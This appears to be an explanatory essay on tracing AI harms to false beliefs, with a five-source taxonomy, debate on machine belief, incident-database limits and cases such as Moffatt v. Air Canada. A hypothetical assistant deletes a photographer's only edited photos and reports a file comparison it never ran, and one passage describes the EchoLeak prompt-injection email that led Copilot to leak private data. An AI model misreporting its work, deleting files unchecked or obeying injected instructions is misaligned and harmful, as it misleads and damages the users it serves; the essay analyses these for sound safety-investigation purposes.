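# Diagnosing Where the False Belief Came From When a Helpful AI System Causes Harm

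## What it means to trace an AI harm to a false belief

Some AI systems cause harm while doing their assigned job because they act on a false belief. Tracing the harm to that belief means stating the belief in a plain sentence and then finding where it entered the system's work. Psychologists and safety engineers have long done the same for doctors, train drivers and plant operators. Most of these AI systems run on language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict what text comes next. Many, called agents, also run commands, edit files and browse the web. Five origins account for many of the false beliefs behind such harms: missing or outdated knowledge, fabricated content, misread intent, misjudged environment state and miscalibrated confidence. This division is a proposal for investigators to test, not an established standard, and it only partly matches older schemes.

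In a hypothetical case, a photographer asks an assistant with access to her computer to free disk space by deleting copies. The assistant finds two folders, "Wedding" and "Wedding-2". It deletes the second and reports that it has removed a duplicate, but that folder held the only edited versions of the pictures.

At least five histories could explain that loss. The backup program may once have put its copies in folders ending in "-2", but stopped in a release that came out after the assistant's training. The assistant may have written that a file-by-file comparison found no differences when it had run no comparison. It may have compared the folders and found that they differed, but taken "copies" to include edited versions when the photographer meant exact duplicates. The folders may have matched when the assistant compared them at nine o'clock, but the photographer saved her edits into one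 of them at ten, and the assistant deleted it at eleven without looking again. Or the assistant may have checked only the names and number of the files, a test that is right perhaps four times in five, and treated the result as certain.

The fix also depends on where the false belief came from. Checking again just before the deletion would have saved the pictures in the nine-o'clock history, but it would not have helped if the assistant had misread what the photographer meant by "copies".

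### The terms

An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, or nearly did. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves "incident" for events that lead to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to one a "hazard". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts these definitions. The psychologist Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, finds no close agreement on what "incident" means and applies it mainly to close calls. The OECD's list of harms is adequate here: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and damage to property (which includes the photographer's loss), communities or the environment.

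A false belief is a false proposition that a system's words and actions treat as true, with no claim about whether the system has a mind. The source of error is the point at which that belief arose, as distinct from the harm it led to. The five candidate sources are these:

- Missing or outdated knowledge: the system lacked a fact, or held one that had ceased to be true. A tax assistant applies last year's threshold.
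- Fabricated content: the system produced something specific, such as a quotation, with no source behind it. A research assistant cites a court case that no court ever heard.
- Misread intent: the system had a false belief about what the user wanted or had authorised. Someone asks for a draft reply to a client, and the assistant sends it.
- Misjudged environment state: the system had a false belief about the present condition of the files, systems or surroundings on which it acts. A coding agent resets a live database that it treats as the test one.
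- Miscalibrated confidence: the system's confidence does not match how often it is right in cases of that kind. A medical chatbot presents a diagnosis as settled where it is right about six times in ten.

The list sorts false beliefs by more than one criterion. Misread intent and misjudged environment state describe what the belief is about, while missing knowledge and fabrication describe how it arose. Miscalibrated confidence describes how firmly the system acted on the belief, and whether that is a separate source is debatable. Because the criteria differ, the categories can overlap. An invented comparison report, for example, is fabricated content that also leaves the assistant with a false picture of the disk. The definition of a source settles this case as fabrication, since the falsehood began with the invented report, but it will not settle every overlap.

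### Whether an AI system can hold a false belief

On a functional reading, saying that the assistant believed the folder was a copy means that it acted as if the folder were a copy. This description is useful because it lets us predict the assistant's behavior. An assistant with this belief would delete the folder without making a backup, report that nothing was lost, and answer "yes" if the photographer asked whether the pictures existed elsewhere.

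The computer scientist McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. He applied this even to thermostats. He also noted that ascribing beliefs can be useful to someone who has the complete program, because the program's state at a given moment is usually hidden and a full simulation may be far too slow. One of his reasons for ascribing beliefs amounts to a description of incident diagnosis. A person can often correct a fault by "diagnosing what is wrong as a false belief" and then examining the machinery only closely enough to find how it represents the belief and what caused the belief.

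Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, so whether an AI has beliefs depends on the theory one uses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalists, who look for an internal representation that carries the belief, with dispositionalists, who define belief by its correspondence to behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several theories to language agents and finds that they have beliefs under a dispositional account. They may not have beliefs under psychofunctionalism, which defines belief using the science of human cognition, because their internal workings differ so much from ours.

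Whether belief talk predicts anything is a question that experiment can address. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They put 16 prompts to each model about every case, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision. From some of the answers they inferred one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed

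logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α and β are constants fitted to each prompt. The condition on β matters. It forces the chance of a "yes" to rise with the belief, so that z cannot become a code for arbitrary behaviour.

For highly capable models the single number worked well. Its predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5. Weaker models scored much lower, and their decisions changed when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a probability threshold. So an investigator has better grounds for attributing beliefs to a strong model than to a weak one. Smolin and Wilder also had two models write out reasoning about a case, then sampled several probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation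 in the estimates. The same model can therefore act on different beliefs in two runs on the same facts, and the belief that matters is the one in the run that caused the harm. These results all concern single decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, which are quite different from the decisions of an agent forty commands into a job. Smolin and Wilder also concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

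Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are sceptics of that kind. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that all words depend on the speaker's intention for their meaning, since marks and sounds have no significance of their own. Without that intention, "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a language model cannot supply the intention. It receives text as numbered fragments that often cut across words, it encodes "bat" the same way whichever bat the writer had in mind, and its training rewards only the prediction of the next fragment. They conclude that if such a model has any beliefs, those beliefs are about which fragments tend to occur together. On that view, the assistant had no belief about anyone's wedding pictures.

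The point about encoding holds only for the input, because a model's later layers compute something different for "bat" depending on the words around it. Even if the whole argument succeeds, the delete command still targeted one folder and not the other, and the description "acted as if the folder were a copy" still predicts the missing backup and the cheerful report. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what these models produce, and an investigator reading a log needs little more than that.

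Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, makes a milder objection. He writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, meaning that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for a model even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word fits most naturally when someone goes to see whether a pot is full of water and then changes what they say and do. A model that only converses cannot go and look. The word requires less caution as a system gains vision, tools and eventually a body. It therefore requires less caution for the photographer's assistant, which can list a folder and act on the listing, than for a chatbot that invents a court case.

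Ezell and colleagues avoid the dispute by claiming less. They call flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides and acts "cognitive errors", but treat these as "an analytic category" of visible faults in outputs and behaviour. Such faults suggest hypotheses about what went wrong without implying a human-like mental state. This is enough for diagnosis, but it leaves behaviour as the only evidence, and a single act is weak evidence. The deletion alone fits "this folder is a copy", "she has a backup elsewhere" and "she no longer wants the edits" equally well. Distinguishing between them requires evidence from the rest of the run, such as what the assistant checked beforehand and what it reported afterwards.

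### Slips, mistakes and wrong models of the process

Reason classifies human error by intention. When an intended action does not go as planned, the error is a slip, such as a physician writing 5 milligrams for 0.5, or a lapse, such as a nurse giving a dose late. When the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate, the error is a mistake. Mistakes can be rule-based, as when a physician adjusts a dose with the wrong formula, or knowledge-based, as when a junior doctor does not know that kidney patients need an adjustment. Reason's 1990 definition of error, which the course material *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes, excludes failures due to chance.

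Most false beliefs lead to mistakes in this sense. The assistant deleted the folder it intended to delete. If it had meant to delete "Wedding-3" and mistyped the name, the photographer would have lost the same pictures to a slip, and there would be no false belief about them to trace.

The two distinctions do not quite match, though. Reason classes misidentification as a slip, and his example is a train driver who sees a red signal as green because it is usually green at that spot. In the five-way sort, that driver has misjudged the state of the environment. In 1982 a Welsh bus driver took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and killed six people. Reason treats this as a slip of habit, but in the five-way sort the bus driver also misjudged the state of the environment. Reason also warns against assuming that a terrible outcome must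 have come from a huge blunder, which is a good reason to keep the source of an error separate from the size of the harm.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) comes closer to the present problem because it covers both people and software. A controller, human or automated, chooses its actions based on its process model, which is its set of beliefs about the current state of whatever it controls. Feedback keeps the model up to date. Accidents can happen when the model doesn't match the process, which may be because the model was flawed from the beginning or because feedback was wrong, missing or late.

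Her main example is the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The reactor also had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed. The operators had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the start-up was slow and added heat. The reactor burst even though its safety devices had worked as designed.

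Of the five sources, outdated knowledge accounts for the false belief about the catalyst, and a misjudged environment state accounts for the one about the temperature. The same explosion involved both, and ending the diagnosis at either would not be sensible. Leveson places operators' errors at a middle level of causation and looks to higher levels for the reasons behind them, such as poor control of changes to the plant. Similarly, a diagnosis that ends with "the assistant falsely believed the folder was a copy" leaves out whoever let it delete files without a way to restore them.

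### Observation, understanding, decision, action

Ezell and colleagues use similar layers. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, and behind them are system factors, such as training data, and contextual factors, such as the agent's tools and information. Following earlier work by Xing and colleagues, they group cognitive errors by four stages that an agent repeats many times in one job. In their example, an agent adding Stripe payments to a web application may overlook an endpoint that already exists in the code (observation) or fail to understand that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly (understanding). It may also choose to build its own card form when Stripe supplies a safer one (decision-making), or leave out error handling when it writes the code (action execution).

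The five sources map onto the scheme unevenly.

| Source of error | Nearest entries in the scheme of Ezell and colleagues | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated knowledge | Gaps in training data (system factor); absent or outdated information (contextual factor) | Poor: outside the four stages |
| Fabricated content | Conclusions from insufficient information (understanding) | Poor: no entry of its own |
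| Misread intent | Misinterpretation of user or developer intentions (decision-making) | Good |
| Misjudged environment state | Failure to notice relevant information (observation); misinterpretation or incorrect assumptions (understanding) | Good, but split between two stages |
| Miscalibrated confidence | Conclusions from insufficient information (understanding); too little consideration of alternatives (decision-making) | Poor: no entry of its own |

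Knowledge falls outside the stages because they describe what happens during a run, and a gap in training exists before the run begins. Ezell and colleagues would record the gap as a system factor and the resulting wrong inference as an error of understanding. The five-way sort gives both the same name, which is simpler but loses some detail. Misread intent has an exact counterpart, but its placement is odd because misreading a request sounds like a failure of understanding. A vague request also counts as a contextual factor.

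Fabrication is the most serious gap, because "insufficient information" covers both a hasty inference and a comparison report that the assistant made up. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, makes this distinction with separate categories for invented information, misread tool output and misunderstood intent. Its checklist also covers whether the agent relied on the invented claim to decide an action or reach the failing conclusion, or only included it as harmless wording.

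Action execution has no counterpart among the five sources, because a badly formed command can do damage without any false belief. But this stage also includes an agent's failure to respond to feedback from its tools. If a backup command returns an error and the assistant carries on as though the backup existed, Ezell and colleagues would classify the incident under action, while under the five sources it would count as a misjudged environment state.

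## Checking that a false belief caused the harm

Because some harms involve no false belief, a diagnosis begins by checking that there is one to trace and that the harm depended on it. Four questions do this:

1. Which proposition did the system act on?
2. Was that proposition false at the time?
3. Would the system have acted otherwise had it held the truth?
4. Would that have prevented the harm?

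If you find no such proposition, or if the answer to any later question is "no", the harm did not come from a false belief held by the system, and looking for the source of one would waste time.

The last two questions are counterfactual, like the "but for" test in the law of negligence. In the 1960s an English judge found that a hospital doctor should have examined a man who was vomiting after drinking tea. The man had swallowed arsenic and would have died anyway, so the hospital was not liable for his death.

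AI incident researchers use a similar rule. Annotators following *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, the AI Incident Database's guide to classifying reported incidents, mark a technology as linked to a harm if the harm might not have occurred had the technology acted differently. They mark "maybe" if the link is unclear. This rule covers the link between the system's behaviour and the harm but not the link between belief and behaviour, so it would also apply to a system that did harm while its beliefs were accurate.

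### A refund rule that did not exist

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is simple enough to take through all four questions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund and did not get it.

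The proposition is that Air Canada grants the bereavement fare to people who apply after travelling. "The chatbot was wrong about bereavement fares" would be too broad, because the chatbot correctly said that the airline offered them.

The proposition was false. The reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests made after the trip. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the decision mentions no policy change in between.

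It is harder to establish whether the chatbot would have replied differently if it had believed the correct rule, because Air Canada disclosed nothing about how it worked. If it drew on a stored script, a corrected script would have produced a correct reply. If a language model composed the reply, the model may have contradicted the correct page even though that page was among its inputs. The chatbot still probably would have replied differently, since nothing suggests that Air Canada meant to promise refunds it did not give. Someone with access to the chatbot could test this by supplying the correct rule and asking again. This case is simpler than one involving an agent, which may state one belief and act on another, because the chatbot's reply was itself the harmful action.

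A correct reply would have prevented the loss. The Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Moffatt could have avoided the overpayment by staying at home or by applying for the reduced fare before leaving. The size of the loss depends on which of these alternatives is used for comparison. The tribunal used the reduced fare. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that should have cost 979.48, so the damages were 650.88.

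### What the questions exclude

In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a worked example of malicious use. The app did what the students wanted, so the harm did not come from a false belief.

The questions do not exclude every malicious user, though. Someone might pose as a nurse to get a dangerous dose from a medical chatbot. The chatbot would have refused if it had known the truth, and the refusal might have prevented the harm. An investigator therefore needs an extra rule that classes the incident as misuse if the user deliberately deceived the system. The false belief is still worth recording, because it shows what the system accepted on trust.

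**An agent can slip while carrying out a correct plan.** For example, it writes that it will delete logs older than 30 days, then types a command that deletes logs older than 3 days. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this an action-level error, in which the plan is appropriate but the agent gets a flag or a shell command wrong.

Slips are a serious rival explanation in long jobs. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and no error is ever repaired, its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p* to the power *t*. At 99% accuracy that chance falls to about one half after 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this kind of failure by removing the need for knowledge or planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn they named a word, and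 the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total:

new total = old total + number for the word

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best performer in this test, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on later turns also fell as the researchers put more errors into the earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect and completed far more steps. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 in one turn.

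The running total also shows how a slip can turn into a false belief. The first wrong total is a slip, but on the next turn the model adds to it as though it were right, so it is now acting on a false belief. The five-way sort has a gap here, because none of the five sources describes an arithmetic slip very well.

Investigators can also easily count too many failures as slips. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents given human-written plans completed only 38.5% of those plans, and 34% of their actions changed nothing on the web page. Some of those ineffective actions were probably slips, but an agent that clicks a button that doesn't work may believe that it does. In that case, the agent had a correct plan but misjudged the state of its environment.

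The command alone rarely shows whether a false belief or a slip caused the harm. The best evidence of a slip is usually a mismatch between the command and what the agent wrote just before it.

**A harmful goal.** *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search results to favour their own products. If the accusations are right, the algorithms did what their owners wanted, and better information about the products would not have changed the ranking. The same applies to an agent that pursues a harmful aim of its own. It may well hold a false belief, but if it would have done the same thing without that belief, the belief did not cause the harm.

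A true statement can also contribute to harm. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound. An evaluation that Hoffmann cites found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number, and that officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls. Even accurate alerts can contribute to that delay, because officers are dispatched to those too.

An investigator should still check whether the assistant was wrong about something else before setting such a case aside. For example, an assistant that gives a stalker someone's correct address may have falsely believed that the stalker was a relative.

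### Malicious use and hallucination in reported incidents

The exclusions would remove a large share of the incidents that reach the public. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. The incidents came from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. The team left out the OECD's incident monitor because software compiles it. Two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, then classified the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

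The list has 14 failure modes, grouped by the stage at which each arises. One incident could be assigned several failure modes, so the counts add up to more than the 499 incidents.

| Stage | Failure modes in Li and colleagues, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Design | Problematic data collection and use (86); poor-quality training data (25); resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | Hallucination (56); failure to comply with contextual norms (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19); failure of safety guardrails (13); failure of common-sense reasoning (2) |
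| Release | Unanticipated use (6); lack of transparency about the model's limits (3) |
| Use | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23); contested use (7) |

Malicious use appears in about 40% of the incidents and hallucination in about 11%, but these shares depend heavily on what the system produces. Malicious use was the most common failure for images, audio and video, where many cases were deepfakes, while hallucination was prevalent among systems that produce text. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what went wrong with a text assistant.

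The 56 incidents include more than fabricated content, because Li and colleagues define hallucination as a system making "false, misleading, or inaccurate claims as if they were facts". In the five-way sort, that covers fabricated content (an invented quotation), outdated knowledge (last year's tax threshold), a misjudged environment state (a report that a missing backup exists) and miscalibrated confidence (a shaky diagnosis presented as settled). The chatbot's reply to Moffatt also fits the definition, although nobody outside Air Canada can tell which source produced it. The count excludes harms in which a system acted on a false belief without making a false claim. Only three incidents involved code as the output, so agents that damage files are rare in the data.

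Li and colleagues call their analysis "strictly correlative" because one can seldom infer the cause of a harm from public reports. When they couldn't tell from a report whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they classified the incident as though the decision had been wrong. This is reasonable for a survey of risks, but in a diagnosis it would mean assuming that the chatbot's advice was false, which is one of the things the investigator has to find out.

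Other counts differ, partly because they cover different incidents. Jiao and colleagues assigned one primary failure to each of 1,331 incidents involving children, and found 228 cases of malicious use and 47 of hallucination or fabrication. Agreement between their coders on failure modes scored 0.67, below the 0.80 researchers usually want for firm conclusions, and they treat these findings as provisional. Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly chosen incidents to AI failure. Her sample included all kinds of AI, such as facial recognition and driver assistance, and her category of AI failure covers bias and malfunctions as well as errors.

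### When a person could also have prevented the harm

A false belief can be necessary for a harm without being its only cause. In incidents where lawyers filed court papers citing cases an AI had invented, Li and colleagues judged both hallucination and improper use necessary for the harm. Improper use meant that the user had not properly reviewed the output.

Following the link would also have prevented Moffatt's loss. But the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and it held Air Canada responsible. Unlike a lawyer, a customer has no professional duty to check. The four questions only establish whether the harm depended on the false belief, so they cannot settle who was at fault.

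A case from Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, shows why it is useful to trace what people believed as carefully as what the system believed. On 20 October 2025 a camera system for detecting guns flagged a student's bag of Doritos. According to the school system's timeline, published by the Baltimore news outlet The Banner, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and armed police handcuffed the student. In a report carried by ABC17 News, a school spokesperson said the principal had not immediately realised that the alert had been cancelled.

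The harm depended on both the system's false belief that the bag was a gun and the principal's false belief that the alert was still live. A human review took place and reached the right answer, but the principal acted without knowing the result. This timeline suggests that Jiao and colleagues are wrong to list the lack of a human confirmation step as a contributing failure. Adding another reviewer would do little to keep the principal informed, but making the cancellation impossible to miss might have kept the police away.

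The two causes may also not be independent. In a British case that Hoffmann describes, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspected cheating. Human reviewers then declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the machine too much and anchored on its verdict. If so, the software's error made the human error more likely, and a reviewer's accuracy without the software would be a bad estimate of how well the check worked.

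Sometimes the person who was supposed to catch the error had no real chance to do so. US safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's autopilot returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. The driver's failure to act in that second did not cause the crash, although earlier inattention may have contributed.

The counterfactual test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada before flying, though there is no evidence that the employee said anything about applying afterwards. Suppose the employee had repeated the chatbot's mistake, and Moffatt would have relied on either answer. Correcting only one of them would not have prevented the harm, so under the test neither error would count as a cause. The investigator should then ask whether the harm would have happened if both errors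 had been corrected.

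## What public incident records can and cannot show

To find where a false belief came from, an investigator needs to know what the system received and did before the harm. Companies and users hold most of that evidence. Outsiders have the public incident record, which consists of news reports, database entries, court papers and whatever a company chooses to publish. These records usually show that a system got something wrong and who was harmed, but Li and colleagues found that they seldom show the cause. The records vary a lot in quality, and a few are good enough to identify where the false belief came from.

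### Four databases built mostly from news

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit articles about AI systems that did harm. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a distinct incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people sent in 4,932 of those submissions.

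People also edit the AIAAIC repository by hand, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes, but it covers controversies and simpler kinds of automation as well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) that it held 2,249 records in June 2026, while the AI Incident Database held 1,505. They took a set of incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six that appeared in both, so anyone who searches just one will miss many incidents.

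The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models pick out the events that count as incidents or hazards. Another model then writes the title, summary, type of harm and severity from three of the articles. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate. An article published more than four days after the event can become a second entry, which probably inflates the total. That total was 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues looked.

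MIT's tracker uses a language model to re-sort the reports in the AI Incident Database and adds no incidents of its own. It sorts them partly by "cause", but this means only whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. A chatbot that invents a court case and an agent that misreads a request would both count as unintentional harm by an AI after deployment. MIT advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model also writes a short justification for each label, which can only be as good as the article it is based on.

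All four databases miss harms that nobody notices or blames on AI. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters: someone must detect the harm, recognise an AI failure, record it and pass the record on, and then a database must include it. Dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are the most likely to get through. These filters probably also skew the counts for the five sources. A deleted folder is obvious within minutes, but nobody may ever complain about a tax assistant that applies last year's threshold. So the number of entries for each source is a poor guide to how common that source is.

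### Why the prompts and logs are missing

A journalist can usually get the victim's account, a company statement and perhaps a screenshot. The full prompt, the log and the exact model version stay with the user or the companies involved, who often have no duty to release them and may have good reasons not to, such as privacy. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) contrasts this with aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish their findings. Of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, only 48 had a report that editors had tagged as a public response. A response counts even if it only acknowledges the incident, so fewer still explain what happened.

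*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes information that is unavailable to outsiders from information that nobody can recover, for example because the system recorded too little or someone destroyed the logs. It also describes how separate faults can be hard to distinguish because incident reports often lack the necessary technical detail. For example, one car may crash after braking suddenly on a motorway, and another of the same model may crash after misreading a stop sign.

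Public incident records have worse gaps when the system is an agent. Wang and colleagues point out that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. An entry about the photographer might read "AI assistant deletes wedding pictures", which fits all five histories that could explain her loss.

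### Known and potential causes

Experts can still make an informed guess. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, presents a scheme for this called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). An annotator records what the system was for, how it worked and which technical failures contributed to the harm, and marks each label "known" or "potential". On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means the label almost certainly applies and "potential" means it probably does.

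In the worked example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after he posted "good morning" in Arabic and Facebook translated it as "attack them". The goal, translation, is obvious from the news story. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking". The annotator also draws on what specialists know about translation systems, such as that Arabic has many dialects and some have little text to learn from. The annotator records a neural network as the method, and includes limited training data and biased data among the failures.

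Annotators infer what broke in a particular system from what usually breaks in similar ones. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but it would give much the same answer if the real fault had been unusual. Annotators also consult earlier labels when they choose new ones, so a wrong guess can spread. The label "known" is easy to misread because it records how sure the annotator is, and an annotator may be quite sure even though nobody at the company has confirmed anything.

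The first batch covered 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time, and the labels split almost evenly between "known" and "potential". By 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 labelled incidents out of more than 750, about a quarter. The database has roughly doubled since then, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that no classification scheme covers all of it.

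The counts on the GMF page also suggest that annotators are less certain about the cause of an incident than about the system's goal. Each "potential" goal listed applies to at most one incident, but "limited dataset" is a potential failure in 26. The labelled incidents lean towards older kinds of AI, with 37 about autonomous driving and only 18 about chatbots. One of the most common failure labels, "misinformation generation hazard", could cover both a fabricated quotation and an outdated fact.

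The two confidence labels would still be useful for the five sources. An investigator who writes "misjudged environment state: potential" records a hypothesis without presenting it as a finding.

### What each kind of cause requires

Ezell and colleagues ask what information an investigator would need. They link each type of information to the three kinds of cause in their framework: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The last column below adds the sources of error for which each type seems most useful.

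| Information | Kind of cause in the framework of Ezell and colleagues | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, documentation, change logs, and logs from the software around the model | System factors | Missing or outdated knowledge |
| User prompts | Contextual factors | Misread intent |
| Web pages and other outside information given to the model | Contextual factors | Fabricated content; outdated knowledge |
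| Tool versions, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the run | Contextual factors | Misjudged environment state |
| Reasoning traces, responses, actions and timestamps | All three | All five, but weak for confidence |

Ezell and colleagues count misreading a request as a cognitive error, but they do not mark user prompts as evidence of cognitive errors. This seems too narrow, because nobody can show that an agent misread a request without seeing the request. Ezell and colleagues also list access to the model itself, mainly so that investigators can reconstruct the incident. That access matters most for miscalibrated confidence, because establishing it takes many similar cases.

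Ezell and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of an incident whose cause is left open. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem, and the public advisories describe what happened but not how or why Copilot complied. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or that it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

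In the first case, Copilot had a false belief about what the user had authorised, which is misread intent. In the second, there would be no such false belief to trace. To decide between them, investigators would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the details of Microsoft's defences, none of which were public.

### Air Canada's refund answer: outdated or invented?

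A court document usually has firmer facts than a news story because each side can challenge the other's evidence. But the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't settle where the error came from, and lawyers have described it differently. The subtitle of Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, a law firm's commentary, says the chatbot "fabricated" the refund policy. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, from another firm, points out that the chatbot may have used fixed replies, in which case the error could have come from an inaccurate or outdated script.

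The decision doesn't show which is right, because Air Canada never told the Civil Resolution Tribunal how the chatbot worked. Moffatt's evidence of the chatbot's reply was a screenshot. In February 2023, an employee wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. This would fit an editable script, but a company might say the same about a language model or the documents it draws on.

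Evidence from outside the case makes it more likely that the answer was outdated. CTV News' *What do Canadian airlines offer in terms of bereavement fares* describes an earlier Air Canada policy that allowed refunds after travel on international flights if the passenger applied within 90 days of the death. *What are AC's rules on Bereavement Fares?*, a post on a travellers' forum, reproduces an old policy with the same time limit. JB0591 (2017) thanked the airline on the same forum, in *Bereavement Fare*, for applying its policy "post travel". Air Canada's *Bereavement travel* page now rules out refunds for trips already taken.

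The chatbot also gave a limit of 90 days, but the match is imperfect because the chatbot counted from the date of the ticket, not the death, and Moffatt flew within Canada. Ninety days is also a common limit for refunds. Moffatt used the chatbot on 11 November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, when a customer-service chatbot was more likely to rely on stored replies than it would be today. This timing slightly supports outdated knowledge as the cause. "Missing or outdated knowledge: potential" seems a fair label, and a dated copy of the chatbot's script could justify changing it to "known".

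The tribunal did not need to determine how the chatbot arrived at its statement. To win a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. When Air Canada provided no evidence of the correct fare, the tribunal assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. That assumption is a fair way to decide a lawsuit, but an investigator can't use it in place of missing evidence about how the software works.

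### The Uber crash in Tempe

An official investigation can establish far more. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had recorded what its software perceived, and the US National Transportation Safety Board published the sequence in 2019.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she was crossing the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a feature meant to prevent braking for false alarms delayed its response by one second.

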